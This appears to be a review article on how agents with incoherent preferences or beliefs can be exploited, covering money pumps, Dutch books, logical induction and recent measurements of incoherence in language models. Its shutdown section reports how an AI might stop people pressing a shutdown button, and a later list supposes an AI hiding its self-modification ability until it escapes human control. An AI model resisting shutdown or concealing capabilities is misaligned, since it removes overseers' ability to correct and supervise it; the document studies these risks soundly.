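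Developers can look for cycles in an agent's preferences without completing any trades. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and the agent's choices from every pair would reveal every cycle among those options. This works only for options the developers thought to include, and only if the agent chooses the same way once it is in use.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions and can check each one for consistency with its earlier choices. It loses 0.01 per check, but checking prevents every cycle. Without checking, it loses 3 per completed cycle.

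| Environment | Cost with the check | Cost without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle arises | 10 | 0 | Don't check |
| One cycle arises by chance | 10 | 3 | Don't check |
| An adversary arranges 100 cycles | 10 | 300 | Check |

The unchecked agent fails the exploitability test in every row because a trader could exploit it, even if none ever does. The prudential verdict varies by row. In the first two environments, the unchecked agent does better than the one that passes the test. Checking is worthwhile only if at least four cycles would otherwise arise.

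Someone deciding whether to add the check may not know which environment the agent will meet. Suppose it will meet either one cycle by chance or 100 arranged by an adversary, and the probability of the adversary is p. The expected loss without the check is then 3(1 − p) + 300p. This is more than 10 when p is above about 2.4%, so even a small risk of an adversary is enough to justify the check.

The agent might lose less if it started checking only after two completed cycles. It would then lose 3 in the second environment. Against the adversary, it would lose 6 on the first two cycles and at most 9.94 on checking the remaining decisions, for a total of less than 16. This assumes that each loss is small and that the agent can notice, without losing anything more, that it has paid to return to where it was.

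The environment can also change in response to the agent. If a company runs many copies of the same learned agent, someone who finds a preference cycle in one copy can exploit it in all the others. One copy's history of avoiding harm is then weak evidence about future losses, because a single discovery can move every copy from the second environment to the third at once.

### Exploiting agents whose preferences are coherent

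An agent with coherent preferences can still lose money if it has false beliefs, for example by buying a fake painting it thinks is genuine. It can also lose because it learns in a predictable way. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study agents that play a game repeatedly and adjust to the results. Over a long game, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as it would have done by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Many such learners are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always play the action that would have earned the most in total so far.

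In their example, the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right while its opponent chooses Top or Bottom. The table gives the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, tiny gain | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the opponent announced how often it would play Top and Bottom, kept to those proportions, and let the learner choose its best reply. The opponent could then average no more than 0 per round. It can do better by changing its play halfway through. Take a game of 1,000 rounds and a learner that always plays the action with the highest total:

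1. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total is slightly above 0. The total for Right is 0, and the total for Middle is −500.
2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, so its total soon falls below 0 and the learner moves to Right.
3. Middle would now earn 1 a round, but its total needs 500 rounds to recover. The learner therefore keeps playing Right until the end, and the opponent earns 2 a round.

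The opponent earns nearly 1,000 and the learner earns about 0. The learner has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more than about 0. But it would have earned about 500 by playing Middle in the second half. Its preferences are coherent, since its only goal is a higher payoff. It doesn't end up with less than it started with, so this isn't a money pump. It does worse than it could have because its opponent can predict how it will react to past play.

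*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman et al., 2017) shows that a seller can use the same method, giving items away in early rounds and overcharging later. The buyer keeps bidding high because its early results were good. With a suitable design, the seller can collect almost everything the items are worth to a mean-based buyer.

No-swap-regret learning prevents this. A no-swap-regret learner also couldn't have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. The learner in the example fails this standard, because it would have gained by replacing Right with Middle every time. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent of a no-swap-regret learner can't average more in the long run than it could by announcing a fixed mix of actions. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs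 always add up to the same amount.

Finding the most profitable way to steer a learner can be very hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study an opponent that knows exactly how a mean-based learner works. They prove that, for a broad class of these learners, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan in every game, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, however, the opponent can get close to the best plan with a simple method, which is to play the best reply in each round to what the learner is about to do.

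This gives learners only limited protection, because the proof concerns the best plan in the hardest games, and an exploiter may settle for an easy profit from a simpler game. In the example with Top and Bottom, the opponent only has to change its action once.

### Being safe from a limited class of traders

Requiring that no possible trader could exploit an agent is often too strict. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. To meet the classic standard, an agent would therefore have to know every logical truth. Every real agent falls short of this, including the person who sold a ticket on Fermat's Last Theorem.

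Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard that a computer program can meet. They treat an agent's degree of belief in a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Their definition has five parts:

- **Market.** A market P is a computable sequence of price lists, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each gives every sentence of a formal language a price that is a rational number from 0 to 1.
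- **Deductive process.** A deductive process D is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂ and so on, in which each set contains all the sentences in the one before. One can think of Dₙ as everything that a theorem prover has proved by day n.
- **Trader.** A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy decides how many shares to buy or sell at that day's prices, and the amounts must vary continuously with the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n.
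- **Exploitation.** On each day n, value everything the trader has gained from its trades so far, including cash, in every world that makes the sentences in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits P relative to D if the set of all these values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.
- **Logical induction criterion.** P satisfies the criterion relative to D if no efficiently computable trader exploits P relative to D.

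For example, suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the theorem prover proves it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could have lost. Its ten shares are now worth $10, and each new share adds another 50 cents of profit. The trader exploits the agent because its profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds $5.

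Garrabrant and colleagues also count arbitrage as exploitation. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either one. If the agent sells shares in them at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth at least $1. A trader that does this every day can make unlimited gains without finding out which sentence is true.

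For every deductive process, there is a program that satisfies the criterion. Its prices converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying a sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The limits of these prices obey the laws of probability. Requiring traders to respond continuously to prices helps the program price sentences that refer to their own price. For example, one such sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, no stable price would exist.

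The criterion still allows large losses. A trader could take a million dollars from the agent as long as the trader's total gains stayed below some limit, and a trader that needs more than polynomial time may be able to gain without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good beliefs. The program also forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions.

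But one can use the same idea to judge preferences. A developer could specify which traders an agent must withstand and how much it may lose to them. In the consistency-check illustration, the agent that waited for two cycles would pass if it were allowed to lose up to 16 units to traders who take 3 per cycle, but it would fail if the traders could demand a million dollars at once.

### Leaving preferences incomplete on purpose

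Thornley defends incomplete preferences because he wants an AI that is useful but doesn't resist being shut down. An AI that prefers a later shutdown may try to stop people pressing the shutdown button, while one that prefers an earlier shutdown may try to press it. He therefore proposes giving an AI preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but preferential gaps between many outcomes with different shutdown times. Further rules for choosing under uncertainty are meant to ensure that the AI doesn't mind shifts in the probabilities of different shutdown times, and so won't give anything up to influence whether the button is pressed.

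John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps of this kind would lead an AI to choose options it liked less than others it could have had. In reply, Sami Petersen proposed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent rules out every plan that it considers worse than another available plan, or exactly as good as one it has already ruled out. Two plans with a preferential gap between them don't count as equally good. If several plans remain, the agent also avoids any that would have been unacceptable at an earlier point when another of the remaining plans was acceptable.

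In the egg and album example, the agent could at first end up with the egg and $1, the album, or the egg alone. The egg alone is unacceptable because the egg and $1 is better. Once the agent has swapped the egg and $1 for the album, it has no preference between the album and the egg alone. Of those two, only the album was acceptable at the start, so under the rule the agent keeps the album.

Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows which choices it will face never ends up with something it likes less than another outcome it could have reached. He proves similar results for agents facing uncertainty, though the result for naive agents also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule doesn't protect agents with cyclic preferences. His proofs require that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next,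 ends in an option that the agent prefers to the first.

Another worry is that repeated choices might gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent knows what choices it may face, because all the plans that were acceptable at the start remain so. Unexpected options can have some effect, however. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg plus $1, then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the album for the egg alone. It will always refuse, as if it preferred the album, to avoid ending up with something worse than it gave up. But Petersen shows that this effect is limited. If the options fall into several groups and the agent can compare them only within a group, it will still be free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. This result assumes that preferences and comparability are both transitive and that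 the choices involve no chance.

Wentworth replied that shutdown depends on how the AI behaves after it has chosen a plan. If it happens to choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may carry out that plan by stopping people from pressing the button. He also compared the AI to two sub-agents, one that cares about what happens if somebody presses the button and the other about what happens if nobody does. Both could gain by agreeing to press it in some situations and keep people from pressing it in others.

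Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an AI willing to be shut down, and said that the other rules in Thornley's proposal are also needed. He also replied that a single agent with gaps in its preferences isn't the same as a group of sub-agents. His results therefore answer the objection that gaps must make an agent exploitable, but they don't show that the design would work. Even if the gaps did lead to losses for the AI, its developers might accept those losses in return for a reliable shutdown button.

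### Artificial agents whose plans reverse

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, human-like abilities) could acquire time-inconsistent preferences in several ways. It might copy them from people, its programmers might choose them, or they might emerge unpredictably from its code. In the last case, Miller and Yampolskiy think inconsistency is almost certain, because most ways of discounting the future produce it.

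Suppose an AI divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t, and on Tuesday it can choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to wait for the 30, because 30/3 = 10 is more than 16/2 = 8. On Tuesday it takes the 16, because 16 is more than 30/2 = 15.

Unlike a person, the AI might be able to change its preferences on Monday so that it sticks to its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest changing the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the AI values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, as it did on Monday, and it waits for the 30. By Monday's preferences this prevents a loss of 2, but it overrides the preferences the AI would otherwise have had on Tuesday, when it would have chosen the 16.

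Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not make such a change, at least at first:

- Its developers may have prevented it from altering its preferences.
- It may not want to alter them, for example because doing so would mean giving up another goal.
- It may find other ways to control its future self, such as leaving it with less intelligence, information or money.
- It may be hiding its ability to change itself until it has escaped human control.
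- It may have something more urgent to do. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that wants as many resources as possible would permanently lose some by delaying even a few nanoseconds.
- It may have no single clock to measure the days since the change, because time passes at different rates for travellers moving at different speeds. A copy that returned from a fast journey to another solar system might discount the future differently from the original.

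The third and fourth reasons mean that attempts to avoid a loss can be dangerous. An AI that makes its future self less intelligent may later make worse mistakes, and one that hides its abilities is harder for people to supervise. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AI's preferences to make them time-consistent from the start.

Programmers who rely on training would have to include choices spread over time. If every training task ended within a day, the AI would never make a plan on Monday and abandon it on Tuesday, so training would never penalise such reversals.

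## Measuring incoherence in language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training in answering questions. Researchers can cheaply ask a model thousands of questions, so its preferences are easier to test than a person's. Most of these tests measure what someone could take from the model by exploiting its preferences, and very few measure losses that anyone has actually suffered.

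### Choosing between pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question gave two descriptions, and the model had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated the comparisons in both orders and took the share of answers choosing an event as the strength of the preference for it. They then drew sets of three events at random and calculated how likely the preferences were to form a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three answers are cyclic.

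*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports a similar result for ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models. They generally satisfied transitivity, and violations occurred only in the versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

These experiments record no loss, because the models neither paid nor received anything. If a model would also pay for each swap, a stable cycle would show that a loss is possible.

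How reassuring the 1% is depends on whether we judge by exploitability or prudential harm. 500 events form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles. An exploiter who can choose the offers needs only one of these cycles, but a model that is offered options at random would seldom encounter one.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any program that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences, and so is open to a money pump. If he is right, every language model fails the exploitability test, and the remaining question is how much harm the failure does.

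### Making one option better

Preferences can look consistent on a fixed list of options but prove inconsistent when the options change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from the earlier experiment and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Versions of a statement about recovering from an illness, for example, might range from slight relief to a complete cure. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

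They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checking that the steps were in the right order, and compared each step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if the rate at which it chose the step over the statement never fell as the steps improved. The table shows how often three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

| Version | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
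|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every version, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one with or without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't reliably increase with model size.

However, their test is much stricter than a test for cycles. A model fails if its rate drops from 50% to 48% at any step. It also fails if the rate drops from 90% to 80%, although it still prefers the ladder's side both times. To build a money pump, a trader needs a step where the rate crosses one half, so that the model usually chooses A over B but usually chooses B over the improved A. The failures therefore show that the model's preferences respond erratically to improvements, but many of them would be useless to a trader.

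### Telling a real cycle from noise

Most researchers who find cycles in a model's answers treat them as random errors around a single ranking. On this view, each option has a fixed score, and the model compares the scores after adding random error to each. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let p(A,B) be the share of times the model chooses A over B. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least ½, the condition requires that

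p(A,C) ≥ the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C)

The reason is that A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C. If errors affect every option in the same way, they should overturn this bigger lead less often than either of the smaller ones. Here are three models that agree on the first two comparisons:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Noise around one ranking can explain the answers |
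| 70% | 70% | 60% | No cycle in the usual choices, but equal noise around one ranking can't explain them |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | A real cycle, because the model usually chooses C over A |

If somebody asks the first model each question once, it gives cyclic answers about 17% of the time. The cycle disappears when they repeat each question and take the majority answer. The third model's cycle remains however many times they ask.

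Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects: which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They measured how far the answers fell short of the condition and compared this with the shortfall that noise around a single ranking would produce. In nearly every case, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. The result held when they fixed the wording of the question and the order of the options.

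One of their examples is clearly a real cycle. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Choices can break the condition without forming a cycle, as the second row shows. They can also break it and still be consistent with the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their data, which lets some options be noisier than others. If C's score varies far more than A's or B's, a model with a single ranking can choose A over B 92% of the time, B over C 58% and A over C only 65%. But no model of that kind can produce the third row, so the athlete example counts against the fitted model.

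Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model draws on several transitive rankings, and that mixing them creates cycles, as majority voting can. Their best-fitting description of DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of almost five rankings for the runaway car. For Gemma 4 31B, it used only one for the runaway car but about three for jokes.

The difference between noise and real cycles matters less when a trader can repeat an offer, because a language model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of having refused it. The first model in the table chooses C over A one time in five. If a tiny payment doesn't change its odds, a trader will need five attempts on average to get it to pay to swap A for C, and about three more in total to get it to pay to swap C for B and then B for A. The model will then have made three payments to end up where it started, even though it has a single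 ranking.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

Most of these studies never require the model to act on its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work, and then start on the one they chose.

More capable models produced fewer cycles among the questions. The correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But some models tended to pick the first option, and others the second. The researchers randomised the positions, so a model that always took the first option would effectively choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional work it was only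 −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relationship among the 13 remaining models.

Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from the content of the options. This is reasonable for the exploitability test, since a trader who controls how offers are presented can lead a model that always takes the first option around any cycle by listing the new item first. But if the software presenting the offers always lists the model's current holding first, the same model will refuse every trade and lose nothing.

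In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. How strongly a model preferred an option changed when the option was moved to a different position, or when a third investment was added that was clearly worse than one of the others. These effects rarely changed the ranking, and would change a choice only when the model was close to indifferent. Buchanan and Foster point out that if a model did have cyclic preferences, a trader who exploited them would be taking money from the person the model was acting for.

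Wang and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but neither study charged a model for swapping one option for another, so the preferences they measured might or might not lead to a loss.

### The largest profit a bettor could guarantee

For beliefs, researchers can calculate the possible loss exactly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about share prices and calculated the largest possible Dutch book against the answers.

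The researchers picked 100 stock-days, each one share on one date in late 2025. They gave the model the share's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, since different users would ask separately.

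A bettor then treats each stated probability pᵢ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if event i happens. He stakes bᵢ on it, with a negative bᵢ meaning that he sells the ticket to the model. If outcome j occurs, his profit is

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. His guaranteed profit is the smallest of these sums over all the outcomes. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a sum under fixed limits, finds the stakes that make the guaranteed profit as large as possible when their sizes add up to no more than 1. The answer is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent.

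In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range. He receives 0.8167/3 and pays 0.7833/3, which leaves him with about 0.011. He keeps this whatever the return is, because he collects and owes a third of a unit if it falls in either part, and collects and owes nothing if it falls outside both.

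The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 is the smallest adjustment that makes them coherent.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even for the most coherent model, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, far more than rounding could explain. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

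The researchers then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS 120B:

- **Irrelevant remarks.** Most of the remarks they added made the answers less coherent, including that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Some made the profit about ten times larger. The biggest increases came from a layperson's guess of 70% and from a remark that the person felt optimistic.
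- **Useful information.** Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit, but giving it a headline about the company, or instructions for making the forecast, increased it.
- **Linked events.** Adding questions about two shares together, or several days together, increased the profit.
- **Repetition.** Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.
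- **Asking everything at once.** When the model gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, the profit almost vanished.

Andrews and Sarkar state that these profits measure incoherence and are not financial returns, since nobody can trade on the models' predictions. Like the money pump index for shoppers, the profits measure a possible loss. They exclude losses from being wrong, so a model that was certain every share would rise by 150% tomorrow would get a perfect score of zero.

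### One conversation or many

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that asking everything together had the same effect on questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They tested whether models followed three rules: an event has the same probability under two descriptions, the probabilities of alternatives covering every possibility add up to 1, and an event is at least as likely as anything that guarantees it. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed in one of 30 scenarios.

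A bettor would therefore find little to exploit in these two models if he had to place all his bets in one conversation, but much more if he could open several.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why larger models might still have this incoherence. Suppose half the training text comes from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it, with each group writing in a slightly different style. The best prediction of the text then depends on the style of the question. If the model gives the claim a 60% chance in one style and 40% in the other, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is true for 40, sell it back for 60 and keep 20 whether or not the claim is true. The model already predicts its training text as well as possible, so more text of the same kind won't remove the gap.

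In small models, Dragonevskiy found that a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by changing the format of a question or negating it. Training a model against a simulated bettor reduced the profit from negation about a hundredfold. But half of the training runs produced models whose answers carried no useful information, until he added a term that rewarded well-judged confidence. In the largest model he tested, near-zero profit often occurred alongside near-total confidence. A developer who rewarded only a low guaranteed profit could therefore produce a coherent model whose answers are useless.

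### What a foreseeable change of belief can cost

A model may also give probabilities that are coherent today but don't match the ones it will give after seeing more evidence. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much this could cost. They compare a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions it would make after an update, weighted by how likely it now considers each piece of evidence. Let D be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. The largest share of the model's wealth that a bookmaker can take for certain is

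D / (1 + D)

Suppose a model has 110 units and gives rain a probability of 70%. It is about to see a weather report. It considers a good report and a bad one equally likely, and would then put rain at 40% or 80%, an average of 60%. So D is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The bookmaker reaches it with three trades, each at a price the model considers fair when he proposes it:

1. He sells the model a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, for 70.
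2. He pays the model 60 for a promise to hand over, after the report, whatever it then considers such a ticket worth. The model now has 100 units.
3. After the report, the model hands over 40 or 80 to keep its promise. The bookmaker pays it the same amount for a new ticket that pays him 100 if it rains.

If it rains, the model collects 100 on the first ticket and pays 100 on the second. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays out. Either way, the model loses 10 of its 110 units. The proof requires the model always to have enough money to cover the most it could owe on everything it has sold. Without that requirement, the bookmaker could take more by raising the stakes.

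The limit applies to any system that predicts and updates, but Reason and colleagues ran their experiments on statistical predictors, not language models. They also checked whether incoherence made the predictors choose worse data to learn from. It often changed the choice, but the loss from a changed choice depended mainly on how accurate the predictor was. For two predictors that were about equally incoherent, this loss was more than eight times as large for one as for the other. A large possible loss is therefore a poor guide to the actual loss, even in a task where incoherence affects decisions.

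### Losses in a task

Filbry and colleagues come closest to measuring harm in language models. In one task, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 questions. In the other, it tries to identify an invented protein by choosing experiments, and the instructions give all the probabilities it needs. They compared the probability the model finally assigned to the right answer with that reached by a program that updates perfectly and chooses its own questions or experiments.

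Without reasoning, every model ended more than 30 percentage points behind the ideal program on both tasks. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program on the simpler version of the protein task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on a harder version when the model could also run code.

In these results, the models actually did worse at an assigned goal. Gemma clearly could have done better, because it did when reasoning was switched on. But the experiment doesn't separate incoherence from other mistakes, since a model that misread the evidence in a perfectly consistent way would also fall behind.

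### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A cycle in a model's answers might be harmless if the answers have little to do with what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies to adopt or people of two nationalities to save. A single ranking predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

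They then asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison paired an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking with one near the bottom. Other language models judged the two pieces of writing without being told which outcome each was meant to fund.

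Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done under an instruction to make a real effort won 76.8% of the time. Telling them they were world-class instead of skilled also helped. Promising money for a harmful cause made the work worse than offering no outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model elsewhere, so it is risky to predict losses in use from a questionnaire. A model can still be money-pumped, though, because a trader only needs it to accept his offers. A model that chooses C over A whenever asked can lose money even if the prospect of C never improves its work.

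### Preferences over time

There is less evidence on time-inconsistent preferences. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. They described the answers with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward delayed by time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so a higher k means more impatience. The value of k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models, between a third and an eighth of the human figure.

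If the formula is right, discounting this slowly leaves less room for reversals but doesn't remove them. Suppose an agent chooses between 100 and a larger sum 30 days later. With k at 0.013, it needs at least 139 to wait if the 100 is available today, but only 107 if the 100 is a year away, so any larger sum between 107 and 139 produces a reversal. With k at 0.005, the range narrows to between 105 and 115. But the questionnaire doesn't test whether a model would abandon a plan, which would require offering it the same pair of rewards at two different distances in time. The results also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. Doing so increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made a larger one oddly patient.

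The same researchers offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions set a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. On these questions, the 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared. Several leading models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the wrong choice incoherent, but it involves neither a reversal nor a Dutch book. If the money were real, the person the model was acting for would not get it in time.

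### The missing experiment

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Chadwick and colleagues that constructs money pumps from language models' intransitive rankings and Dutch books from their probabilities. This work shows that losses are possible, but no published experiment appears to have taken a model through a full cycle of trades and recorded what it lost.

To test exploitability, an experimenter could find three options that a model reliably ranks in a circle, give it a budget, and charge it for each swap. The experimenter would reveal all the offers in advance in some runs and one at a time in others. It would also matter whether the trades took place in one conversation, where the model could see that it had already held an option, or in several with no shared memory.

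A prudential measurement would take the choices a model faces in ordinary use and compare what its user ends up with to what the user would have had if the model had refused the swaps. The rate of cycles can't replace this comparison. Suppose one shopping assistant has cyclic preferences over 5% of all triples, but never completes a cycle because it buys each kind of product only once. Another has a single cycle, among three internet plans, and changes plan every month for a fee of 20. Its user loses 240 a year, even though nobody set out to exploit the assistant.

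The experimenter would also have to test whether making the model's preferences transitive helps its users, for example by running a second copy with repaired preferences and checking whether its users end up with more. If the repaired copy settles permanently on the most expensive of the three plans, its user could save 240 in fees and still be worse off.
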